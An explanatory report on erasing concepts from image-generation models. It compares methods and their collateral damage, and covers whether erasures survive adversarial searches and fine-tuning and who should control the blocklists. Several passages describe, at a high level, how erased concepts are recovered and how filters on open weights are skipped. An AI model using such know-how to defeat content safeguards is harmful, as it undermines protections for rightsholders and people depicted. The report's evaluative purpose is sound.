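| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
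| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model worked well until about 100 erasures. By 500, it had trouble generating everyday scenes unrelated to the artists.

### From five concepts to a hundred

Most methods before 2024 could erase fewer than five concepts at once, according to *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own method, also called MACE, erased 100.

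One obstacle was that a word's meaning leaks into the rest of the prompt, because the text encoder uses context. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with the end-of-prompt marker's, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first removes traces of the target from the words around it, using a calculation much like UCE's. It then trains a small add-on called a LoRA module for each concept, which stops the model from attending to the target's name in the parts of the picture where the target would appear. Finally, it merges the modules into the model's weights with another calculation, because a simple weighted average made them interfere with one another.

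Shared names were another obstacle. Erasing the actor Paul Walker can damage pictures of the actor Paul Wesley. The model's first steps produce a vague face that could become almost anyone's, and later steps determine whose it is. MACE concentrates its training on the later steps, so that it can erase Paul Walker without disturbing the early steps that all Pauls share.

Longer lists soon followed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method called EMCID that made over 1,000 edits at once. The number of edits isn't very informative on its own, since UCE could also erase 1,000 artists if the developer ignored the effect on everything else. *SPEED* (2025) tested lists of 10, 50 and 100 celebrities and found that UCE got worse at preserving celebrities who weren't on the list as the list grew.

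### Two ways to reduce interference

*Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaPre, a method that finds the directions in which many targets overlap and limits changes there. It also concentrates the changes in weights that respond differently to targets and neutral prompts. Like UCE, it needs no training, and it erased 50 concepts in 120 seconds.

The researchers used one test with 50 kinds of object and another with groups of look-alikes, such as breeds of dog. In each group of look-alikes, they erased two concepts and tried to keep three. A classifier then checked how often it could still recognise each object:

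| Model | 50 objects: erased | Look-alikes: erased | Look-alikes: remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 87.7% | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| MACE | 78.9% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| ScaPre | 3.9% | 5.8% | 76.3% |

UCE has a perfect score in the first column, but it also erased nearly all the look-alikes (last column), and its CLIP score for everyday scenes fell from 31.43 to 22.23. MACE did little damage because it erased little. ScaPre removed most of the targets and lost about ten percentage points on the look-alikes.

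In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed that Stable Diffusion became worse at drawing people in general as they erased more celebrities. Their method groups related targets under a parent concept, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird", and trains one module for each group. The module can change the model only in directions at right angles to the parent, which is how the second edit in the two-dimensional example protected Luigi.

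In a test that erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four kinds of explicit content together, classifiers recognised 83.4% of the remaining celebrities and 65.0% of the remaining objects, compared with 78.5% and 50.6% after MACE. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the targets have little in common. This could be a problem for a film studio that wants to block a snowman, a raccoon and a dragon.

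The two teams got very different results for MACE. In the test by Tu and colleagues, a classifier still recognised 9.2% of the erased objects, compared with 78.5% when Deng and colleagues used MACE to erase just ten objects. The teams used different objects and classifiers, and each tested MACE as a rival to its own method, so a poor score may partly reflect poor settings. We should therefore be cautious about comparing figures from different papers.

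### How Erasing Thousands of Concepts works

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) went well beyond these lists in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*. Their method is more complicated than UCE, but each step deals with a recognisable problem. Suppose the developer wants to erase the actor Chris Evans from the model.

The encoder gives his name a slightly different embedding in every sentence, so the researchers collect its embeddings from 2,582 sentences. They compress each embedding to 32 numbers and model the results with a mixture of four Student's t-distributions, which resemble the normal bell curve but allow for more points far from the centre. In a trial with 50 celebrities, a detector still recognised 9.0% of the erased faces when the researchers used normal distributions and 0.2% when they used t-distributions.

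Next comes the substitute. The researchers blend the clouds of three other actors, in this case Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth, and calculate how to move Evans's cloud onto the blend with as little total movement as possible. This is known as optimal transport. An unrestricted version tends to send each point to one of the three actors, so a user who asked for Evans might get Tom Cruise, who could reasonably object. The researchers therefore allow only a transformation that stretches, rotates and shifts the cloud as a whole:

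new position = Az + b

where z is a point in Evans's cloud, A is a matrix and b is a fixed shift. The result usually lies somewhere between the three actors and produces an unfamiliar face.

UCE needs someone to list the concepts to preserve, which is impractical with thousands of targets. Seo and colleagues instead take samples from the edge of each target's cloud, where the pictures look less like the target, and train the model to leave them unchanged. In the trial with 50 celebrities, moving that edge outward to expand the erased region from 70% to 99.9% of the cloud reduced recognition of the targets from 2.3% to 0.2%, but also reduced recognition of the remaining celebrities from 89.7% to 82.5%. They chose 80% for the long list.

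A module placed before the cross-attention matrices then learns to move the targets and leave the edges alone. For the long list, it contains 16 small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses 12 of them for each piece of text. If M is the module's adjustment, t a target embedding, s its substitute and a a sample from the edge, training minimises

‖W(t + M(t)) − Ws‖² + λ‖W(a + M(a)) − Wa‖²

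This has the same two parts as UCE's formula, one for erasing and one for preserving, and λ sets the balance between them. The important difference is that M doesn't have to be a matrix. In the two-dimensional example, it could move Mario and leave both Luigi and Wario where they were, which no single matrix can do. When the researchers replaced the experts with a linear layer of the same size, the detector recognised 7.9% of the 50 erased celebrities instead of 0.2%.

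Anyone with a copy of the model could delete a separate module. Seo and colleagues therefore deliberately damage the model by adding noise to the matrix that receives the module's output, then train the module to compensate. Without the module, the model draws badly. In the 50-celebrity trial, the detector recognised the remaining celebrities in 89.4% of pictures with the module and 7.2% without it. This deters simple deletion, though not necessarily other ways of recovering a concept.

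Preparing the data for the long list took 5.6 hours on one graphics card, and training took another 2.8 hours. MACE took 81 hours for the same list, and CPE, an earlier method that also attaches modules to the model, took 242 hours.

### What 203 raters saw

The long list contained 2,072 concepts: 949 celebrities, 693 artistic styles and 430 characters. Seo and colleagues erased them from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tested the model on these and on 1,034 others meant to remain. Each of 203 raters compared 40 pairs of pictures, with one picture from the original model and one from an edited model, and judged whether the second kept the concept and whether it kept the quality. The raters didn't know which method had produced the second picture or whether the concept was supposed to disappear.

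The table gives the share of pictures in which raters thought the concept was still present, first for erased concepts and then for concepts that were not erased. A good method has a low first number and a high second one.

| Method | Celebrities | Artistic styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 87.9% / 90.1% | 83.1% / 86.6% | 84.6% / 84.3% |
| UCE | 20.0% / 27.8% | 25.4% / 24.0% | 20.7% / 14.0% |
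| MACE | 39.6% / 46.8% | 31.0% / 31.7% | 16.2% / 16.2% |
| SPEED | 21.6% / 21.7% | 14.3% / 19.4% | 9.8% / 12.7% |
| CPE | 16.4% / 54.4% | 22.4% / 60.0% | 11.5% / 43.0% |
| Erasing Thousands of Concepts | 9.9% / 68.8% | 13.0% / 71.9% | 13.0% / 71.9% |

SAFREE adjusts the prompt's embeddings while the model runs and doesn't change the weights. It preserved the remaining celebrities best, at 90.1%, but only because it barely erased anything. UCE, MACE and SPEED damaged listed and unlisted concepts almost equally. Only CPE and the new method clearly distinguished between them, and the new method did so better. The new method's identical figures for styles and characters may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

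SAFREE's 90.1% also gives a rough idea of the highest score to expect, since raters sometimes say no even when a picture has hardly changed. The new method scored 21 percentage points below that, which means it lost nearly a quarter of the pictures of celebrities it was meant to keep. Everyday scenes fared much better. Their FID was 14.04 before the erasure and 13.96 after it, while MACE's rose to 88.34.

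The raters made 8,120 judgements, or about 226 per method for each group, such as erased or remaining celebrities, if the sampling was even. That is enough to show that the new method's lead is not luck, but it leaves more than 700 of the 949 erased celebrities unrated for any one method. The 9.9% could mean that every erased celebrity still appears in one picture out of ten, or that about 94 of them still appear every time, a difference that would matter to an actor who has asked a developer to block their face.

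Seo and colleagues also had an AI model, Qwen2.5-VL, judge the same pictures. It gave the new method 15% for erased celebrities and 96% for remaining ones, whereas people gave it 9.9% and 68.8%. Like the human judges, the model ranked the method best overall, but it seems to have missed much of the damage that people saw.

The same problem affects the trial with 50 celebrities, which used an automatic celebrity detector. The method scored 0.2% for erased celebrities and 89.4% for remaining ones, close to the unedited model's 90.9%. Preservation was 20 percentage points lower with a list of about 2,000, but the two trials used different judges, so their results aren't directly comparable and the drop may not be due to the longer list. A detector only identifies whose face is in a picture, so it may accept one that a person would say has changed.

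The researchers repeated the human test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a newer and much larger model, with 515 erased concepts and 153 raters. Raters saw erased celebrities in 23.1% of pictures and remaining ones in 72.9%. For characters, the figures were 11.7% and 69.3%. SAFREE again erased almost nothing, keeping 94.8% of the celebrities it was meant to erase. The new method works on the newer model, but it let erased celebrities through more than twice as often as in the first test, even though the list of erased concepts was much shorter.

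### The damage from erasing one concept

The teams above tested their own methods. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested five methods developed by others. They erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4, prompted the model for related concepts, and used an automatic classifier to check whether these appeared. The table compares MACE with Receler, which trains the model to resist prompts designed to bring the erased concept back.

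| Erased concept and related request | Unedited | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes, such as cat and tiger | 85.0% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| Similar artists, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne | 69.0% | 49.2% | 22.8% |
| Members of a category, such as goldfish and guppy | 92.1% | 66.9% | 36.7% |
| Common pairs, such as sun and moon | 88.5% | 70.7% | 57.5% |

Collateral loss, the damage to concepts nobody meant to erase, is therefore large even when the list has only one entry. UCE did the least damage in this test, keeping 82.7% of the look-alikes, but it left the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of pictures, compared with 8.1% for Receler.

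Amara and colleagues asked 11 people at their institution to compare 50 pairs of pictures each, and most preferred the pictures from the unedited model. The group is small, but its preferences agree with the automatic measurements.

They also tried adding neighbours to the list of concepts to preserve. When they erased "cat" and protected tigers and panthers, the images of tigers and panthers improved, although some distortions remained. But as they protected more neighbours, cats gradually reappeared in the images. The two-dimensional example suggests that this happens because each neighbour held in place leaves the target less room to move.

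Erasing a concept together with its synonyms left fewer visual defects in related pictures. The average score for freedom from defects was 78.3% with synonyms, 71.9% for the concept alone, and 71.4% with unrelated concepts. This supports grouping related targets and suggests that an entry for "cat" should include "kitten" and "tabby", which a developer would probably want anyway.

The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) covered a wider range of problems, testing 33 concepts across celebrities, styles, characters and kinds of explicit content. It measured, among other things, how precisely each method hit its target, how well it worked in other languages and how well it resisted attacks. No method was best at everything, so a developer may need different methods for different blocklist entries. Some damage to harmless pictures is acceptable when removing sexual images of children, but much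 less so when removing a cartoon character.

*eval-unlearn* (2026) compares methods more fairly by running them on the same base model with nine standard measures, and publishes the results on a leaderboard. This should make discrepancies like the two scores for MACE easier to explain.

### Which concepts suffer most

Artistic styles are especially vulnerable. In tests by Amara and colleagues, erasing Degas noticeably changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. The same could happen to living illustrators. If one asks a developer to block her style, the model may also lose the style of another illustrator, even if he uses the model to sketch his own ideas.

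Erasing a concept can also damage close relatives in the same category, as happened to the guppy when Receler erased the goldfish. With longer lists, the damage can spread to the whole category, as when erasing celebrities made pictures of people in general worse. People who share a name with a target are at risk for the same reason as the two Pauls.

Whether a developer notices the damage depends on which remaining concepts it tests. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erased 25 concepts at once and checked 75 others, a third of them chosen for their similarity to the erased ones. A developer that erased Mario could check Luigi and Wario in the same way, but it would probably not think to test a figure from a Bulgarian folk tale.

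Collateral loss is also harder to notice than a mistaken refusal. When a prompt filter blocks "Frozen", the user sees an error message. After an erasure, someone who asks for a tiger may get a bad one and assume that the model isn't very good at tigers. Even a user who complains can't tell which of the 2,072 concepts erased together caused the damage, and the developer may struggle to find out.

### Newer image models

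Most of these results concern models from 2022, which are built differently from many current ones. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) studied four newer models: Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two sizes of Infinity, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of by removing noise.

All four models pass the prompt's embeddings through a narrow layer on the way to the part that draws the image. The researchers' method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a copy that splits the information into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To erase a concept, BLOCK finds the features that its name activates and redirects them to what an empty prompt would produce. Building the replacement takes about 10 to 100 minutes, depending on the model, and each erasure then takes about a second or less.

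On Flux, BLOCK removed the target object in 93.2% of pictures, and a classifier recognised other objects in 96.6%, about as often as with the unedited model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, UCE removed the target more often than BLOCK (84.5% against 68.0%), but BLOCK preserved more of the other objects (93.0% against 82.2%).

Measuring the erasure of styles was harder. The classifier from an established benchmark, trained on pictures from an older model, recognised the intended style in only 2% to 6% of the pictures the newer models made before any erasure. It would have counted the other 94% or more as successful erasures. The researchers instead used another AI model as the judge, which agreed with two human raters on 84 of the 89 pictures where both raters saw the intended style. Even this judge recognised the right style in fewer than a third of the pictures Flux made before any erasure, so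 Flux's results for styles are weak evidence about collateral loss.

Kumar and colleagues also erased up to ten concepts one after another, which is closer to how a developer would use a blocklist, since new requests arrive over time. UCE's combined score for erasing and preserving fell sharply with each addition, as the two-dimensional example suggests it would, while BLOCK's declined only gradually. But ten concepts is still a very short list, and Seo and colleagues erased all the concepts in their much longer lists at once.

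*EAR* (2025) described erasure methods for models that build pictures piece by piece as "relatively scarce". It noted that training on single-word prompts is not enough for these models, because they understand language better. For example, someone who asks for a moustached man jumping on turtles may still get Mario. None of these tests covers video, where a model like Seedance would have to keep an erased character out of every frame.

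## Whether erasure lasts and how a mistaken erasure can be undone

A model that no longer draws Mario on request may still contain much of what it learned about him. That should worry Nintendo, because someone may find a way to get the model to draw him again. Users, on the other hand, need a concept restored if a developer erases it by mistake, and the developer may not be able to do that without affecting other blocklist entries.

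### Whether the concept is gone

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate two aims that people often confuse. Removal means that particular training data no longer influence the model. For a large generative model, this usually requires training a new model without those data. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, by editing the model or putting a filter around it. Under these definitions, concept erasure is a kind of suppression, even though its name suggests removal.

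Removing material from a model's training data doesn't necessarily stop the model from producing something similar, or vice versa. CommonCanvas, an image model, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which excluded Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him because the training set included personal photographs in which he appears. If someone objects to a company training on her family photographs, an edit that stops the model drawing her face doesn't answer her complaint, because she wants the photographs removed.

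Erasure methods also differ in how much of a concept they leave in the model. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish edits that destroy the model's ability to draw a concept from edits that only steer requests for it elsewhere. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles in Stable Diffusion v1.4, first with ordinary prompts and then with an automated search for unusual inputs that might bring the concept back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts that should have survived.

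| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, unusual inputs | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-u, which retrains most of the model | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO, which trains against such searches | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent, which trains the model to draw the target badly | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All four methods seem to work on ordinary prompts, but the search shows that UCE mostly steers requests away from a concept the model can still draw. The two methods that resisted the search damaged unrelated concepts much more.

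Even those two were not safe in every test. When the researchers gave STEREO's model partly finished pictures to complete, the erased concept came back in up to 21.2% of them. A failed search doesn't prove that a concept is gone, because the search may have missed it. These searches generally need a copy of the weights, so the figures matter more for models that people can download than for those they use through a website.

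Seo and colleagues tested their own method against two published attacks. One succeeded in 1.4% of attempts and the other in 52.8%. Extra training against attacks reduced these rates to 0% and 28.8%, but increased the time for training and generating the test pictures from 0.35 hours to 3.31. The 0.35-hour run must have used a short list, since training on the long list of 2,072 concepts took 2.8 hours. They therefore don't seem to have measured how well the method resists attacks when it uses the long list.

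Later work has found the same trade-off. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports that, in tests on sexual content, the most robust method switched off the neurons associated with the target. The paper's own method was slightly less robust but preserved other concepts better. *TEA* (2026) found that erasing a concept in the text encoder resisted attacks better than editing other parts of the model. The problem persists in newer models. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovered erased concepts from both Stable Diffusion and the more recent FLUX.

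### Concepts that return after further training

An erased concept can also come back when nobody is trying to recover it. People who download a model often train it further on their own pictures (fine-tuning). In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. The researchers call the return of erased concepts "concept resurgence."

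| Method | Erased celebrities recognised after erasure | After fine-tuning on other people |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's erasure. The effect was smaller for Iron Man, the only character tested, who appeared in 10% of pictures after fine-tuning when ESD had erased him and 37% when EraseDiff had. With ESD, resurgence also worsened as the list of erased concepts grew, but this did not happen with the other six methods in the study.

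UCE did far better here than in the search for unusual inputs. Suriyakumar and colleagues think this is because it directly redirects the target's name. Damage to the model may also be part of the explanation. When Seo and colleagues used UCE to erase 50 celebrities, a detector recognised only 1.4% of the celebrities who were supposed to remain, and a model that can hardly draw any celebrity has little to recover. But Suriyakumar and colleagues say they concentrated on settings in which the models stayed useful, so the two teams may have used UCE quite differently.

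To explain resurgence, they analysed a simplified diffusion model in which every operation is linear. Suppose the erasure has worked perfectly. Further training still pushes the weights back towards the erased concept, by at least

2 × √(1 − αₜ) × √γ

γ measures how much the changes made by the new training overlap with the erased concept, and αₜ measures how much of the original picture, as opposed to noise, remains at step t. Any overlap above zero produces some push. The minimum push is proportional to the square root of γ, so an overlap of 1% gives a tenth of the minimum push that complete overlap would. Real models are not linear, so the formula can't predict the percentages in the table, but it helps explain why training on one set of faces brings back another.

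Users may even get an erased concept without asking for it. After fine-tuning, one model from which cars had been erased drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. Four of the seven erasure methods, including UCE, had this problem in at least one test.

People also use fine-tuning to teach a model to draw their own dog or face. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) describes the paradox that the personalisation tools that make open models useful can also restore what a developer has erased. It would be hard to prevent people from restoring erased content without also restricting personalisation.

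### Why released weights cannot be recalled

If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can replace it overnight, and every later request goes to the new version. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can remove the official download but cannot change or delete the copies on other people's computers.

Erasing a concept from a later version of a model can do little about a version that is already public, since anyone who wants the concept can go back to the older one. A mistaken erasure is just as hard to recall. The developer can publish a corrected model, but people who have fine-tuned the faulty one would have to repeat their work to benefit.

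Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible if a later user accidentally restores an erased concept. It would be harsh to blame a portrait studio that fine-tuned a model on its own photographs and had no reason to test whether the model could generate Iron Man again. Before release, the developer could at least fine-tune the edited model on some harmless pictures, check which erased concepts return, and publish the result.

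### Adding an entry

When a new request arrives, a developer can edit the model again, or go back to the original weights and erase everything on the now longer list.

In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested repeated editing by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. An AI model then tried to name the person in each picture. CEASE is the researchers' own method, and Sculpting Memory is an earlier one designed for repeated erasure.

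| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Remaining celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% |

Models edited with UCE or Sculpting Memory could generate almost no celebrities, whether or not they were on the blocklist. Under some methods, images for earlier blocklist entries also deteriorated. A request for Tom Cruise produced visual noise, although the edits should have replaced him with an ordinary person.

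The explanation builds on the earlier example of Mario and Luigi. Each edit adds a small matrix αᵢβᵢᵀ to the weights, where βᵢ determines which prompts the edit affects and αᵢ the direction in which it pushes their output. For an unrelated prompt c, the squared size of the total push is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢᵀc)(αᵢᵀαⱼ)(βⱼᵀc)

After 100 edits, this sum has 100 terms for single edits and 9,900 for pairs of different edits. If the edits point in similar directions, the pair terms make up most of the sum.

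Wu and colleagues traced the interference to two causes. They had redirected every erased celebrity to the word "person", so each edit disturbed "person" and similar prompts a little more. The edits also tended to push in overlapping directions. CEASE therefore prevents edits from changing "person" and, when it detects interference, makes the new edit perpendicular to the main directions of the earlier ones. Protecting "person" accounted for most of the improvement, raising recognition of the remaining celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2% by itself.

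These tests stopped at 100 edits and used only versions of Stable Diffusion and ordinary prompts. Nobody seems to have measured what happens when a developer who has already erased 2,000 entries from a model erases one more. With the method of Seo and colleagues, it may be safer to start again from the original weights, which would take about eight hours for a list of that length. Retraining avoids making new edits on top of old ones, but it may slightly change how the model treats every existing entry.

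### Removing an entry

If the developer discovers that Mario should not have been on the list, subtracting the edit that erased him may not be a simple fix, because later edits to the weights may depend on it.

In the two-dimensional example, moving Mario's output by d also moved Luigi's by 0.8d. If the developer then decides to erase Luigi too, and Luigi's output also has to move by d, the second edit only needs to add the remaining 0.2d. If Mario's erasure turns out to be a mistake and the developer subtracts that edit, Luigi's output ends up only 0.2d from where it started, so most of Luigi's erasure is undone even though it was correct. Mario's output does not return exactly to its old position, because Luigi's edit still moves it by 0.16d.

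*Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* (2024) avoids this by computing a separate change to the weights for each concept, so the developer can restore one concept by leaving out its change and keeping the others. The paper showed that this was feasible after erasing several concepts, and noted that other methods had overlooked restoration. Its tests combined only about three concepts at a time, and there seems to be no comparable test with hundreds.

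Another option is to leave the model's weights unchanged. *Concept Corrector* (2025) does this by checking the image partway through generation and steering the rest of the process away from any listed concept. Because the weights are intact, deleting a concept from the list should be enough to restore it. However, anyone who runs the model on their own computer could skip the check just as easily.

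A developer might also try to restore Mario by fine-tuning the model on pictures of him. The resurgence results suggest this would be risky, since training on some celebrities brought back others. The most dependable remedy is to keep the original weights and rerun the erasure without the mistaken entry. UCE can do this in under a minute. The method of Seo and colleagues trains one module for the whole list, so removing a single name would require retraining the module.

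### New model versions and retesting

An edit fits one set of weights, so a developer that releases a model with a different design can keep the list of names but has to compute the edits again. Seo and colleagues used a larger module and a different boundary around each concept for Stable Diffusion 3.5 than for v1.4. *TEA* reports that its method works on both models. Neither result shows how well one long list keeps working over several generations of a model, which seems to be another gap in the evidence.

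A developer that builds a new version by fine-tuning an already edited model risks bringing back what was erased. It would do better to fine-tune the unedited weights and then apply the erasures.

Every change then requires a new test. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses two measures after each erasure. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures in which a classifier fails to find an erased concept, and retention accuracy is the share in which it finds a concept that should remain. Unlearning accuracy can be misleading, because a picture of pure noise counts as a successful erasure.

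Testing can take longer than the edit. The edited model of Seo and colleagues took 6.17 seconds to draw a picture. Five pictures of each of the 3,106 erased and remaining concepts in their large test would take

3,106 × 5 × 6.17 seconds ≈ 27 hours

on one graphics card. Five may not be enough, either. If an erased actor still appeared in one picture out of ten, five pictures would all miss him 59% of the time. A 95% chance of catching the fault requires 29 pictures of each concept, or more than six days on the same card. A large developer could divide the work among many cards, but a small group that publishes open models may well test only a sample.

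### What an affected user can see and do

Content ID's dispute process has serious faults, but uploaders at least have a claim to dispute, whereas a user who asks a model for an erased concept gets only a poor or substituted picture. The right-hand column below is an inference from how erasure works, since there seem to be no studies of users who have run into a mistaken erasure.

| Feature | Content ID | Concept erased from the weights |
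|---|---|---|
| Notice to the affected user | YouTube tells the uploader about the claim | None, because the model still produces a picture |
| Identified claimant | The claim names one | The picture does not show who asked for the erasure |
| Stated reason | A match with the claimant's material | None |
| Deadline | 30 days to answer a dispute, 7 to answer an appeal | None |
| Remedy | The claimant releases the claim and the video or its revenue returns | The developer edits the model again or goes back to older weights |

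Suppose an actor called Helen Marsh objects to fake pictures of herself, and a developer erases her from its image model. A museum wants a picture of a nineteenth-century botanist, also called Helen Marsh, whose portrait was in the training data. A journalist wants a caricature of the actor for an article about a lawsuit she has lost.

The museum could upload a film about the botanist to YouTube without trouble from Content ID, which compares recordings, not names. If the journalist's video report included a clip from one of the actor's films, the studio might claim the report. The journalist would learn who made the claim and could dispute it as fair use, but the story might be old by the time the studio answered.

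When the museum asks the edited model for "the Victorian botanist Helen Marsh", it gets a woman in a bonnet with an unfamiliar face. The word "botanist" may distinguish the request from the actor enough to avoid the edit, but Seo and colleagues designed their method to recognize a name in many contexts. If the museum has no portrait to compare, it may print a stranger's face on a poster. A living baker called Helen Marsh would lose less, since the model had never learned her face.

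The journalist will notice that the caricature looks nothing like the actor, but she won't know why. If she complains, the developer cannot make an exception for one article unless it has kept an unedited copy of the model. She can hire an illustrator or use another generator. If the weights are public, she could fine-tune the model on photographs of the actor, but so could the people who were making the fakes.

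A developer could restore some of what the table shows is missing by keeping a searchable list of erased concepts and warning anyone whose prompt names one. The warning could give the reason for the erasure and an address for complaints. Outsiders may also be able to identify erased concepts by examining the model, the subject of *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026).

### Choosing between erasing and filtering

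For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a filter is usually the better choice for disputed entries because it is easy to correct and the developer can keep a record of the requests it stopped. As Bogen and colleagues note, a filter does require the developer to keep some knowledge of the concept, since a program that recognises Spider-Man must have learned what he looks like. They also point out that neither filters nor edits can tell a lawful parody from an infringing copy. With a filter, though, a person can review what was blocked.

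When a model's weights are public, anyone who runs it can leave out the filter. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues cite a 2022 tutorial with a title about removing a safety filter "in 5 seconds". Reversing a good erasure takes more time and skill, and most people who download a model will probably never try. The erasure also carries over into apps whose makers never thought about filtering.

Erasure is therefore worth its drawbacks for sexual images of children, because no user has a lawful request for them and nobody will later ask the developer to restore the concept. The developer should also remove such images from the training data, since an edit leaves their influence in the weights. The case for erasing actors and cartoon characters is weaker. Someone determined to make fakes of Helen Marsh can retrain the model, but the museum, which only wanted a picture of a botanist, probably won't know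 that it needs to retrain it.

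## Who should control the lists

When the developer erased the actor Helen Marsh from its model, the museum that wanted a picture of her namesake had no say in the decision. The developer could have left it to an industry association, a charity, a public office or a court.

A good controller would know who holds the rights, have little to gain from listing too much, let outsiders check the list, and be able to correct mistakes. None of the candidates does well on all four.

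| Controller | Knows who holds the right | Temptation to list too much | Open to outside checks | Can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightsholder | Usually, for its own works | Strong, since a refused parody costs it nothing | Seldom | Can withdraw its own entry |
| Model developer | Seldom | Strong if it fears lawsuits | Only if it chooses | At once with a filter, slowly after erasure |
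| Industry consortium | Only what its members know | Some, since members share the blame | Little so far | Can delete an entry, but each member restores its own posts |
| Specialist charity | Judges pictures, not ownership | Some, since a missed abuse image looks worse than a wrong entry | Yes, through auditors | Can delete an entry for every company |
| Public registry | Knows what applicants declare | Little for the office, more for applicants | Yes | Can correct the record but not the refusal |
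| Regulator or court | Can find out by hearing evidence | Depends on political pressure | Courts more than regulators | Can order a remedy, often slowly |

### Rightsholders and developers

Rightsholders argue that they know their works best, and they are mostly right. Disney can say what it added to Winnie-the-Pooh in 1966, for example, while a developer could only guess. But Disney doesn't know why a particular user wants a picture of the bear, and it has little reason to care whether the purpose is lawful. Civil-liberties groups therefore object that rightsholders cannot speak for users.

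Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, describes what happens when rightsholders and platforms settle the rules between themselves. Sag calls arrangements such as Content ID "DMCA-plus" agreements because they go beyond what the 1998 law requires. Fair use is still part of the law, but what users can post depends on choices that companies have built into software. Sag sees some benefit in this, since a platform with a good filter may be able to host more of what its users make. But nobody has a common measure for comparing the lawful speech a filter blocks with the infringement it prevents.

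The company running the system may not be neutral either. Grosse Ruse-Khan calls platforms "functional sovereigns" because they write the rules, enforce them with their own software and judge the disputes. YouTube also seems to keep 40% to 50% of the advertising revenue from claimed videos, so it earns money whether or not the claim is right.

A generator that blocks a picture earns nothing from it, but fear of lawsuits can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer loses ten cents in goodwill when it refuses a lawful request, and expects to lose $10 in legal costs when it draws an infringing picture. If q is the chance that a request would lead to infringement, refusing is cheaper whenever

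q × $10 > (1 − q) × $0.10

This is true for any q above about 1%, so the developer would refuse up to 99 lawful requests to stop one infringing picture. Competition gives the developer a reason to refuse fewer requests, because users whose requests are often refused may leave for another generator. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox* may also have reduced the $10. Neither gives the developer any reason to find out whether a particular refusal was fair.

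Whoever keeps the list, the developer has to take part in the remedy, because only the developer can change its filter or its model.

### GIFCT's shared database

GIFCT's database of terrorist material is an example of a list that companies maintain jointly. A member that finds a terrorist video on its service computes the video's hash and adds that hash to the database with a label. GIFCT never holds the video. At the end of 2024, 33 platforms belonged to GIFCT, and about two dozen were using the database or preparing to.

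Because GIFCT leaves the response to each member, one company may delete every match while another keeps those in news reports.

GIFCT has broadened its criteria. At first, members could list only images and videos from organisations on the United Nations sanctions list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. The UN list gave the companies an outside authority to rely on, but it did not cover the man who livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. That year GIFCT began accepting footage made by attackers, and it later added their manifestos and branded propaganda.

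By the end of 2024, about 91% of the database's 2.3 million hashes had a label describing the behaviour involved, and 76% of those were labelled "glorification of terrorist acts". So roughly 1.6 million hashes were there because a company had judged that something glorified terrorism. That judgement is much easier to dispute than whether a group appears on a UN list.

Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it agreement. This does not show that the rest of the list is accurate, because members choose which entries to comment on. Members also sometimes remove a hash because they no longer have the original file. This is sensible, since nobody can check such an entry, but it may let some copies of a real terrorist video back onto other platforms.

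In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) used GIFCT as a main example of companies removing content together without adequate oversight. Outsiders could not see what was in the database or who had added it, and they had no independent way to challenge an entry. After the Christchurch attack, members announced they had added more than 800 hashes of the footage, but outsiders could not tell whether any were hashes of legitimate news reports.

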